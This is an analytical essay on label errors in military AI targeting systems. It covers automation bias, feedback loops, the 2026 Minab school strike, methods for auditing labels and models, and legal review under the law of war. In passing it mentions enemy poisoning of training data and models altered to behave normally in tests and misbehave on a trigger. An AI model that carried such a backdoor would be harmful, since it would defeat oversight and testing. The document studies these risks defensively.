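People make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. People who have seen a hundred correct recommendations have less reason to examine the next one closely. The cadets' habit of trusting well-tested sources has a similar weakness. If testers scored a system against analysts' mistaken labels, reviewers will hear that it is accurate and follow it more often.

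### When the reviewer shares the error

The wrong recommendations in the experiment were random, so they did not match any mistake the cadets were already inclined to make. A model trained on analysts' labels, however, will tend to be wrong where the analysts were wrong, and the reviewer may have taken the same courses, read the same manuals and worked under the same supervisors as they did. If they all learned that careful handling of a package suggests explosives, the model will flag a man carefully loading water, and the reviewer is likely to agree after seeing the same careful handling in the footage.

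Suppose a model recommends 100 people as targets, of whom 60 are fighters and 40 are civilians. Two reviewers each check the full list, and both approve all the fighters. The first has separate evidence, such as reports from people who know the neighbourhood, and rejects 30 of the 40 civilians. The second has only the footage and the analysts' usual way of interpreting it, and rejects 4.

| | Reviewer with separate evidence | Reviewer with the analysts' habits |
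|---|---|---|
| Civilians rejected | 30 | 4 |
| People approved | 70 | 96 |
| Civilians among those approved | 10 (14%) | 36 (38%) |

A second reviewer with the same habits would remove few of the remaining 36, because he would tend to miss the same people. A less experienced reviewer from another service, or someone who knows how local people dress, drive and carry things, might catch more.

Working with a model can also change the reviewer's own judgment. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases*, ran three experiments in which people did a simulated medical diagnosis task, some of them with help from an AI that made systematic errors. The AI's errors influenced the decisions of the people it helped, and they kept making the same errors when they later did the task without it.

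The participants were not soldiers and the diseases were not real, so the size of the effect in a targeting cell is unknown. If the effect occurs there, switching off a faulty model will not restore the judgment its users had before. Their later labels would also be a poor standard for testing a new model, because they could contain the old model's errors even though people had produced them without software.

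### How approvals become labels

When an officer approves a recommendation, the file lists the target as confirmed. An engineer who builds the next training set may use that entry as an example of "hostile", even though the main evidence for it was the previous model's score. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data that it or its successor learns from.

In the example above, the reviewer with the analysts' habits would add 96 "hostile" labels to the data, 36 of them wrong. An engineer who judged the model by how often officers accepted its advice would rate it higher when the reviewer missed more of its errors. The rating would be 96% with this reviewer and 70% with the more careful one, although the model was right about 60 people in both cases.

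The new labels may also look stronger than the old ones, because an officer has apparently checked each of them.

A feedback loop can distort the data even if every record is true. Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of hostile activity, but the army has 60 past records from A and 40 from B, perhaps because A is closer to its base. The software assigns all surveillance to the district with more records. Full surveillance would find ten incidents a month in either district, so A gains ten records a month and B gains none. After a year, A has 180 records and B still has 40. A's share of the records has risen from 60% to 82%, although only half of the hostile activity is there.

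The result depends on how the army divides its surveillance.

| Division of surveillance | Records in A after a year | Records in B after a year | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more records | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| In proportion to past records | 132 | 88 | 60% |
| Four-fifths to the district with more records, one-fifth to districts chosen at random | 168 | 52 | 76% |

If surveillance is allocated in proportion to past records, the original imbalance in those records will, on average, stay the same. A year of new data will seem to confirm the imbalance, even though it determined where the data was collected.

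Watching some places at random gives engineers the means to correct the totals, though it does not correct them by itself, as the last row of the table shows. Over the year, the random surveillance finds about 12 incidents in each district, which suggests that they are equally dangerous. Engineers can also use all the new records if they divide each district's count by its share of the surveillance. A had 90% of the surveillance and produced nine records a month, while B had 10% and produced one, so the adjusted figure is ten for both. With so few records from random surveillance, chance could easily produce 15 incidents in one district and nine in the other, so the army would have to keep sampling for longer than a year or set aside more than a fifth of its flights. Commanders may resist either, since random surveillance leaves fewer flights for the places they are worried about.

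Random surveillance corrects the choice of where to look, but not how analysts interpret what they see. If they mistake water for explosives, they will do so in both districts. To keep such mistakes from returning to the training data, an army would have to exclude approvals until separate evidence had confirmed them, and mark which entries began as a model's recommendation. Some analysts could also label footage without seeing the model's output, provided they had not already spent months working with the model.

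It is not known how often such loops occur in military systems. Unit 8200's ranking tool had the connection such a loop needs, because intelligence officers' feedback went back into the algorithm. But checking whether the loop enlarged any error would require the successive versions of the training data, which the unit has not published.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault.

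The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International showed the building inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances had been added by early 2016 and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Anyone comparing old and new images could have seen that the site had changed.

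The American target data was apparently out of date. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that Central Command had created the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed the changes and written a note about them years before the strike, but other staff missed it and the military's systems were not connected.

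In July, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform also contained more general alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is right, people overrode a correct machine output, which is the opposite of automation bias.

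Human review should have been another safeguard. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said that the base was probably on a list the military had built up over decades, and that reviewers would have looked over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If those reviewers had only the outdated information, they had little reason to doubt that the site was military. They could have asked for computer vision to check satellite images for changes, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

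The pace of the strikes made careful review harder. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people could check targets at the same time. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time available to review intelligence was "exceedingly small".

### How far AI was responsible

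Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, and that the mistake was more likely an ordinary human error. They said the language model Claude did not create targets directly, though it worked with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti's sources argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since it can process far more images and public information than people can. A scan of Iranian business listings was enough to turn up the school.

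The emphasis changed in September, when Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had found that outdated intelligence, stale satellite imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed to the strike. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* credits these findings to a Bloomberg report and describes the use of Maven as excessive. Its headline says that Palantir's AI caused the strike, which is more than the reported finding supports.

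The March and September accounts could both be right. Maven could have displayed an old database entry unchanged, and staff could have trusted the entry more because it appeared in a modern system alongside live data. The software would then have worked as designed, and relying on it would still have contributed to the deaths. But the public cannot read the document that the September reports describe, and "reliance" could also mean that Maven recommended the building or moved it up the list.

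A United Nations fact-finding mission investigated the strike separately. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the possibility that the missile had hit the school by accident during an attack on the base next door, and concluded that the United States had targeted the school building itself. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Its conclusion that the building was targeted is compatible with the reports about old data, because a force can hit the building it aimed at and still be wrong about what the building is.

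As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, members of Congress said, and Central Command kept it. The in-depth intelligence review that the Defense Intelligence Agency normally does had not begun by early July, according to Cohen's sources. An official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review and was taking so long because the failures went back years. In July, President Trump said he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". Until the Pentagon publishes a report, the account of the old database entry depends mostly on anonymous officials, though several news organisations have reported it and the satellite images are consistent with it.

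### An old entry or a learned error

An outdated database entry and an error learned in training can both lead to a strike on a school, but they are different faults.

| | Old database entry | Error learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | A record of one site that nobody has updated | A pattern that the model applies to many sites |
| Where it causes mistakes | At that site | At any site that resembles the mislabelled examples |
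| How to correct it | Update the record | Correct the labels and retrain the model |
| Public evidence at Minab | Press reports citing officials, and satellite images | None |

To establish a learned error, someone would have to show that a model classified the building as military because of patterns in its training data, not because the database already listed the site. A good sign of such an error would be if the same model gave high scores to other schools beside bases, including ones that had never been on a target list. No published account describes such a test or says that a model scored the building. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary to ask how far the military had used AI in the Iran strikes. The Pentagon's investigators may know whether a model scored the school, but for now Minab is evidence of old data and poor checking, not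 of a model that learned from past targeting mistakes.

Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who had warned that the military undercounts misidentifications, told O'Connor that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

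A later model could still learn the error in the old entry. American and Israeli forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month of the war, and engineers might want to use those strikes as training examples. If they took a hit on the intended building as proof that the target was correct, they would label the picture of the school as a naval building. One such label among 13,000 would hardly matter. But if the list contained many former military buildings that had since become schools or clinics, the model could learn to treat new walls, separate entrances and playgrounds beside a base as signs of a military target.

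## Auditing the training data and the outputs

Engineers would need to find entries like the school at Minab before training a model on the 13,000 targets that American and Israeli forces struck in Iran. Finding such entries is the purpose of an audit, in which people who did not produce the data or the outputs check them against evidence. A full audit checks the labels and then the trained model, because a model can fail even after learning from correct labels. Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from civilian collections of photographs and text, where an expert can often settle a doubtful label by looking again.

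### Where each label came from

Auditors start by finding out who made each label, when, and on what evidence, such as footage, an intercepted call or an informant's report. They also need to know whether the label began as a model's recommendation. With these records they can pull out every label that depends on an informant who turned out to be lying, or notice that six reports about a house all repeat one claim. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that an enemy could also corrupt the training data on purpose. Auditors would have a good chance of spotting entries that nobody can trace to a source, but a false story that the enemy told to a real informant would look like any other report.

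A record of where a label came from doesn't show whether the analyst read the evidence correctly. The Kabul labels would have passed a provenance check, since real analysts made them from real video on a known date.

Next, auditors attach the findings of later inquiries to everything that came from the same strike, including images, written reports and labels for people nearby. They should keep the original label beside the corrected one, so that they can count which kinds of evidence misled analysts and later test whether the model repeats the mistake. This step corrects only the records of strikes that somebody investigated. Militaries record far less civilian harm than ground surveys find, so if an entry has no correction, most likely nobody has checked it.

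Each entry also needs the date someone made it and the date someone last checked it against new evidence. Copying the entry into a new database should change neither date. At Minab, a wall separated the school from the naval base by 2016, so an entry that nobody had rechecked since then would have stood out ten years later. Entries should expire at different rates, because an airfield may stay an airfield for fifty years while a phone can change hands in an afternoon. Auditors can remove expired entries or send them back for checking. Dates do not help auditors find entries that were wrong from the start.

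### A second team

A second team then labels a random sample of the cases without seeing the first team's answers. Suppose the teams label 100 people, each marks 30 as hostile, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Some of that agreement is luck. If each team had picked its 30 people at random, both would mark the same person 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both would leave the same person unmarked 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, gives credit only for the part beyond chance:

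κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Kappa is 1 when the teams always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

The correction matters most when hostile people are rare. If each team marked only three of the 100 people as hostile, and just one person was on both lists, the teams would agree on 96 people, 95 of whom neither team had marked. Chance alone would produce about 94% agreement, so kappa would be only 0.31.

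A low kappa means the label depends heavily on who does the labelling. Auditors can often find out why by reading the disputed cases. One analyst may have been careless, or the teams may have understood "suspicious behaviour" differently.

A high kappa is harder to interpret, because the teams may share a mistake. Suppose independent evidence later shows that the 20 people both teams marked were hostile and the other 80 were not, so each team was right about 90 people. The 20 people they disagreed about were all carrying containers. Both teams then take a course that teaches them to treat careful handling of a container as a sign of explosives, and label the same 100 people again.

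| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams mark the person hostile | 20 | 40 |
| Only one team does | 20 | 0 |
| Neither team does | 60 | 60 |
| Agreement | 80% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Labels each team gets right | 90% | 80% |

The course made the teams agree perfectly but doubled each team's errors. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing a second team with a different background and giving it evidence the first team lacked. They should also remove the first team's commentary from the files.

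### Software that looks for suspect labels

Relabelling everything by hand would take too long, so researchers have written software that picks out the labels most worth checking. The best-known method is confident learning. Engineers split the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and use it to score how likely each example in the remaining part is to belong to each class. They repeat this until every example has been scored by a model that wasn't trained on it. For each class, the software averages the scores for that class among the examples labelled with it. If an example labelled "civilian" has a higher "hostile" score than the average for examples labelled "hostile", the software flags it.

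Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tried this on ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They showed each flagged example to five online workers, using only a sample of the flagged examples in the largest collections, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels were.

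The software also missed many errors. Experts reviewed a sample from ImageNet, one of the image collections, spending an average of 67 seconds on each picture. They rejected 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones, which would raise the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. More than half of the unflagged errors were pictures that fitted two labels equally well, so their labels were not entirely wrong. An army can use flags to decide which labels to check first, but it should also check a random sample of unflagged labels to find out what the software misses.

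Confident learning assumes that labeling mistakes depend only on the true class, as when people confuse tigers with cheetahs. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that in practice they also depend on the particular example. Analysts who mistake water for explosives, for instance, mislabel mainly those civilians who are carrying containers.

In the earlier example, analysts wrongly marked 40 of 100 people with containers as hostile but labelled 100 people without containers correctly. A model whose only input is whether someone has a container gives people with containers a "hostile" score of 60% and people without them a score of 30%. The average "hostile" score among people labelled "hostile" is 50%, and the average "not hostile" score among people labelled "not hostile" is 59%. The software compares each person's scores with those two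 averages.

| Group | Label | People | Wrong labels | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Hostile | 60 | 40 | No |
| Container | Not hostile | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| No container | Hostile | 30 | 0 | Yes |
| No container | Not hostile | 70 | 0 | No |

The software flags 70 correct labels and none of the 40 wrong ones. An engineer who reversed every flagged label would make the data much worse. A real model would have more evidence than a container, and would do better if something else in the footage distinguished fighters from other people. But if analysts make the same mistake in most cases of a certain kind, the predictions of a model trained on their labels will tend to match the wrong labels.

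Models can also memorise individual mistakes. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on sets of photographs in which 8–58% of the labels were wrong. By the end of training, the models' predictions differed from fewer than 2% of the labels, so comparing the two would have made the data look almost free of errors.

Li and colleagues instead calculate how each example would change the model's weights if training continued. The size of the change shrinks once the model has memorised a label, so they ignore size and use only the pattern of changes across the weights. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" produces a different pattern from other pictures labelled "dog". Their software tries the closest alternative label and flags the example if that label fits better. On the same photographs, the number of labels it flagged was 54–96%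 of the number that were actually wrong, and at least 93% of the flagged labels were wrong.

The method did worse on mistakes that are easy to make. In one set of photographs with 100 classes, it caught 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between similar ones. Mistaking a civilian for a fighter who wears the same clothes and lives on the same street is probably more like confusing two similar classes. The method was also weaker on text than on images, which matters for written intelligence. Given one wrong label and one right one, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 72% of the time for text and 95% for images, compared with 50% for guessing in either case.

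This method could be useful for secret data because the owner runs the software and hands over only a few numbers per example (eight if the only labels were "hostile" and "not hostile"). An outside auditor could then estimate how many labels were wrong without seeing any footage, but would have to trust the owner to run the software honestly.

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) trains a separate model for each group of people, which could reveal mistakes that analysts make mainly about one ethnic group. Auditors would have to name the group in advance, and most of its labels would have to be correct. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that comparing labels with the predictions of strong existing models uncovered many more errors than confident learning did. Models trained elsewhere have not learned these analysts' habits, so they could help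 check labels like "truck" or "child", but their training gives them no special ability to identify who belongs to an armed group.

A language model can also compare labels with the documents they came from. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) does this with chest scan labels and radiologists' reports, and examines whether each mismatch is a wrong label or a misreading by the language model. An army could search in the same way for "no civilian harm" labels that are based only on the absence of a log entry. This check won't catch a label that matches an incorrect report.

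In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) found that none of the methods they compared performed best in every setting.

Some labels cannot be corrected by any calculation. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) sets out a condition for correcting labels. For every kind of case, the share of negatives wrongly labelled positive and the share of positives wrongly labelled negative must add up to less than one. The rule described in the leaked Haymaker account fails this condition. Staff labelled a dead man of military age an enemy unless evidence cleared him. Among the men whom no evidence cleared, they therefore mislabelled 100% of the civilians and none of the enemies, so the sum is exactly one. For these men, the label carries no information about who was an enemy and who was a civilian, and only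 new evidence could supply it.

### Testing the trained model

Wrong labels in a test set can make the worse of two models look better, so auditors should correct the labels before comparing models. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet pictures whose labels they had corrected. The model that ranked first on the original, wrong labels came 29th on the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last came first. The larger models had apparently learned the labellers' habits as well as how to recognise what was in the pictures. ImageNet had too few mislabelled pictures to change the ranking on the full test, but an army with a larger share of wrong labels in its records could choose the model that best imitates its analysts' mistakes.

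The test should use cases that independent evidence has settled, such as people whose membership in an armed group was confirmed or ruled out by captured documents, buildings that somebody visited, or radar tracks of aircraft with known flight plans. Auditors can then count both the civilians the model flags and the fighters it misses. But settled cases are not typical. Captives, for example, all come from places that troops could reach.

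Auditors should also hold back all the data from one province, or from the latest six months, and test the model on it. This would reveal problems like those Maven had with jungle and snow, but if the same analysts labelled both the training and test data, it would not reveal a mistake they make everywhere.

Testers need to report results for each place separately because, as Maghool and Ceravolo warn, an overall score can hide or even reverse the pattern within subgroups. Suppose an old model is right about 95 of 100 desert cases and 630 of 900 city cases, or 72.5% overall. Its replacement, tested on a different mix, is right about 810 of 900 desert cases and 60 of 100 city cases, or 87% overall. The replacement has the higher overall score but is worse in both the desert (90% against 95%) and the city (60% against 70%).

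Another test uses pairs of cases that differ in one irrelevant feature. Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy, although many migrant workers use them. Auditors could copy 1,000 people's records, change only the type of phone contract, and count how many people the change moves across the threshold. They would not need to know who was hostile, because the result should be the same for both versions of each record.

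Testing pairs finds only the biases that somebody thinks to look for. A model may also pick up the same information from other features, as the program at St George's did with race. And people can disagree about which features are irrelevant. An analyst may insist that fighters prefer prepaid phones, and auditors would then need evidence of how many other people use them.

Before anyone relies on the model, the army can run it on live data without showing its advice to decision-makers. Auditors would learn how well it performs with broken feeds, bad weather and new tactics. The model could not influence anyone's labels during this period, and drones could keep watching some of the people it would have recommended as targets. A silent trial cannot reveal automation bias, since no officer sees the output. It could also miss sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models altered to behave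 normally in tests and misbehave only when a particular trigger appears.

Once officers start using the model, auditors need a log of every recommendation, including the input, score, threshold, model version, and what the officer saw and decided. If a tool were updated as often as Unit 8200's, nobody could work out which version had picked a given name without version numbers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep a readable record of their reasoning. Auditors could use it to find a recommendation that relied on an old report, but only if the record matches how the system actually reached its answer.

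### Investigating a random sample

The most direct way to measure a model's errors is to choose some of its recommendations at random and investigate each one as thoroughly as an official inquiry would. The choice has to be random because the cases that attract complaints are not typical. The number of cases needed is

*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *p* is the expected error rate, *e* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an error rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. If 10% of those cases turned out to be wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%. The figure is nearly the same for a list of 30,000 names as for a list of a million.

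| What the auditors want to know | Cases to investigate |
|---|---|
| Error rate near 10%, within 3 points | 384 |
| The same for each of six districts | 2,304 |
| Error rate near 10%, within 1 point | About 3,460 |
| Share of cleared people who are hostile, near 0.2%, within 0.1 points | About 7,700 |

Each district needs its own sample. If auditors spread 384 cases over six districts, they would have 64 in each and a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too wide to tell a district with 8% errors from one with 14%. Estimating how often the model misses fighters takes the largest sample, because fighters are rare among the people it clears. Auditors also need a new sample when the threshold changes or a new version of the model is introduced.

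Investigating 384 people properly would be slow and sometimes dangerous, but militaries have benefited from less thorough versions of the same idea. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by the research organisation CNA, describes CNA's analysis of civilian harm records for the international force in Afghanistan. In about half the incidents, the supposed target was itself civilian, whereas commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near valid targets. CNA also tracked the share of operations that harmed civilians each month. In January 2011 it saw the rates rising for several types of operation and told headquarters. Headquarters changed its practices, and the rates fell. This is CNA's account of its own work, and other changes may have contributed to the fall, but it is a rare case of a military acting on such figures during a war.

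### When nobody can establish the truth

The sample-size formula assumes that investigators can determine whether each threat assessment was correct, which is the hardest part of the audit. The person assessed may be dead or living in enemy territory, and even his neighbours may not know whether he belonged to an armed group.

Suppose investigators settle 300 of the 384 cases and find that the model was wrong about 30. The error rate among the settled cases is 10%, but the other 84 may be different. The rate across all 384 could be anywhere from 8%, if the model was right about every unsettled case, to 30%, if it was wrong about every one. Auditors should report both ends of this range.

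They can narrow the range by choosing some of the unsettled cases at random and investigating them much more thoroughly. If they sent people to investigate 20 of the 84 and found five errors, they could estimate that about 21 of the 84 were wrong, which would put the overall error rate at about 13%. With only 20 cases the estimate is rough, but they no longer have to assume that hard cases resemble easy ones.

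Auditors can also ask smaller questions, such as "Is this the same car?", "Is that building a school?" and "Was he carrying a weapon?" These often have answers that someone can check, while "Is he a fighter?" may not. An army could use a training range to test the Kabul analysts' inference from careful handling. It could film volunteers from a drone as they load water, laptops and dummy explosives, then ask analysts and the model to tell the loads apart. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* takes a similar approach to ordinary data sets, degrading the inputs in known ways so that researchers know why a label became doubtful. An army could do the same by blurring its footage or narrowing the view. The range would not reproduce the pressure of an expected attack, and the volunteers might behave as the test's designers imagine fighters behave.

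Outside organisations can supply some of the missing evidence. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (2025), in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, discuss the records that the United Nations, the Red Cross and civil society groups collect, as well as those of armed forces. They want the data to cover both casualties and damage to services such as water and electricity, and to record victims' age, gender and disability. Such records are good evidence that a child died or a clinic closed, but weaker evidence of whether a dead man of 25 was a fighter, because his family may not know or may not want to say.

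Northcutt and colleagues found that their corrected labels were sometimes wrong even when all five workers who reviewed them had agreed. One of their difficult examples was a picture of a male whose exact age nobody could determine. An analyst who has to decide from drone footage whether someone is a "military-age male" faces the same problem, usually with a much worse picture. If reviewers cannot tell from the evidence, the right label is "unknown."

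### Models that warn of civilians

Some researchers propose using models to look for civilians instead of enemies. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* draws on more than 2,000 incidents and identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm, to find specific problems that AI could solve. Earlier CNA proposals include software that detects people walking into the target area, recognises a red cross or red crescent on a roof, or detects that surveillance has lost the target and is following a civilian. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) also describes AI's potential for limiting civilian harm, but says it must supplement human analysts, not replace them.

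Auditors could check many of these outputs more easily than a threat score. Anyone can recheck a photograph for a red cross. An army could test whether software detects a swapped target by driving two of its own similar cars through a busy junction and seeing which one the software follows. A false alarm usually does less harm than a wrong "hostile" label because it delays a strike instead of causing one, but crews who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

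Palantir sells a tool of this kind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes its Target Workbench, which the company demonstrated in June 2025. Before a strike, the tool searches for schools, hospitals, homes and similar places within a user-chosen distance of the target. The search always includes the military's No Strike List, which can be out of date, and users can add sources such as phone locations, social media posts or aid groups' photographs. Optional AI tools detect civilians moving through the area, and the user confirms or rejects each detection.

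The magazine's account describes what the tool is meant to do but contains no error rates, so it is not evidence of how many civilians the tool finds. David Deptula, a retired general, called such tools "very, very useful", but said they would not apply in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict saw a tension between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to assess who is near a target.

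A model that warns of civilians has to learn from records too, and each likely source has gaps.

| Source | Civilians the model might miss |
|---|---|
| Drone footage in which annotators have marked people | People indoors, and people who rarely appear in the footage, such as wheelchair users |
| No-strike lists | Pupils and patients in new schools and clinics |
| Phone locations | Young children, people without phones, and everyone when the network fails |
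| Civilian casualty files | People whom a crew mistook for fighters |
| Users' confirmations and rejections | Anyone the users also overlooked |

The hardest label to get right is "no civilians". CNA found confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings in areas of heavy fighting where the military believed there were no civilians. Footage of the empty courtyard outside such a building could enter the training data as an example of a safe place to strike. Failing to see civilians doesn't establish that there are none, just as a person's absence from a list of known fighters doesn't establish that they aren't a fighter. CNA also reported that the statistical models behind collateral damage estimates had never been adjusted to match the results of actual strikes, so engineers who used those estimates as labels would train the new model on untested estimates.

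Bruun and Bo note that collecting more information about a local population, so that the model recognises everyone in it, can mean more surveillance and less privacy for the people it is supposed to protect.

Annotators could avoid one inherited error by labeling every visible person "person" instead of deciding who is a civilian. If engineers took civilian labels from strike files, men whom crews had mistaken for fighters would count as enemies, and the model would learn not to warn about people like them.

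Users' responses could reintroduce a similar error. An officer who expects an empty street may reject the detection of a faint shape near the target, and if engineers record that rejection as a false alarm, the next model will be less likely to flag such shapes. Engineers could guard against this by sending a random sample of rejected detections to separate reviewers before using any for training.

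## Who can require an audit

An armed force could run all of these checks on its own software, but whether anyone can require it to depends on the law of war, its ministry's policies and national legislation. Most of these rules deal with weapons and do not clearly cover software that only gives advice.

### Duties in the law of war

The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but they accept that some of its basic duties bind every state as customary law, which comes from what states generally do and regard as legally required.

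Under the duty of distinction, armed forces must tell civilians from combatants and may aim attacks only at combatants and military objects. When in doubt about a person's status, the protocol also requires them to treat that person as a civilian. The labelling rule in the leaked Haymaker account reversed this presumption for dead men of military age. Labelling someone after his death may not have broken the protocol, which governs how forces treat people rather than how they record deaths. But a model trained on those labels would apply the reversed presumption to living people.

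Under the duty of precaution, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. These duties fall on people, so they apply whether a commander's information came from a scout or from Maven. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, concludes that commanders need a better technical understanding of decision-support systems and enough time to verify the targets these systems generate.

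Whether "everything feasible" includes auditing training data is unsettled. A commander approving a strike at night cannot recheck 10,000 labels, but the ministry that bought the software had months to do it. An article on protected emblems in Just Security similarly argues that teaching models to recognise such emblems is a feasible precaution. It also notes that an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters near the Lebanese border in November 2023 after they had handled water jugs, as the aid worker in Kabul had. Testing how a model scores people who carry water would take little effort, and an army that knows about these deaths would struggle to argue that the test is not feasible.

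The duty of precaution is a weak basis for demanding an audit, however, because the law generally judges a commander by what he could reasonably believe at the time. The Air Force inspector general found no breach of the law of war in the Kabul drone strike for roughly this reason. If testers tell an officer that a system is 90% accurate, he may reasonably trust it, even if they measured its accuracy against mistaken labels. Everyone involved could then have acted reasonably even though the system was wrong far more often than they thought.

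These duties also apply only in armed conflict. American strikes on alleged drug-smuggling boats had killed nearly 200 people by June 2026, according to Amnesty International USA's *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act NDAA Markup* (2026). Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) argues that human rights law governs those strikes. If so, an audit rule based only on the law of war would not cover software used in them.

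### Is targeting software a weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine, before it uses a "new weapon, means or method of warfare", whether international law would forbid that use in some or all circumstances. The state's own lawyers carry out the review, and it does not have to publish the result. Britain has ratified the protocol, so it must do these reviews. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

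The case for reviewing decision-support systems rests largely on the word "method". Software that selects the people an officer will consider attacking changes how a force fights, even if the missiles stay the same. Lawyers reviewing a missile check how accurately it hits what the crew aims at, but a faulty targeting model can lead a crew to aim an accurate missile at the wrong house. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require legal reviews of such systems.

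One argument against reviewing these models as weapons is that commanders also choose targets with the help of maps, radios and spreadsheets, which nobody reviews as weapons, and lawyers could not examine everything that informs an attack. Another is that almost any advisory system has lawful uses if a person checks its advice, so a favourable review might mean little.

States could answer the first point by requiring a review only for software that nominates targets, ranks them or estimates civilian harm. This would cover Lavender, which reportedly rated how likely a person was to be a militant, but not a map that shows where a house is. The second point is harder to answer. A review would be useful only if lawyers examined how staff will use the system, including how long they will have to check each name.

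Frequent retraining makes legal review harder. A substantial change to a weapon normally calls for a new review, and retraining can change whom a model flags even if its code stays the same. Unit 8200 updated its ranking tool about 150 times during 11 days of fighting. At one version a day, a lawyer would have needed about five months to review them all.

As a compromise, lawyers could approve limits in advance, covering the sources of the training data, the definition of a target, the lowest permitted threshold and the results a new version must achieve on a fixed set of settled cases. Engineers could then correct a wrong phone number without waiting for a lawyer, but adding civil defence workers to the list of known militants would require a new review. This would work only if somebody other than the engineers checked that each update stayed within the limits.

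### American and British policies

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which include auditable data sources. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not extend to systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. It therefore adds no duty to check the labels for software like Maven.

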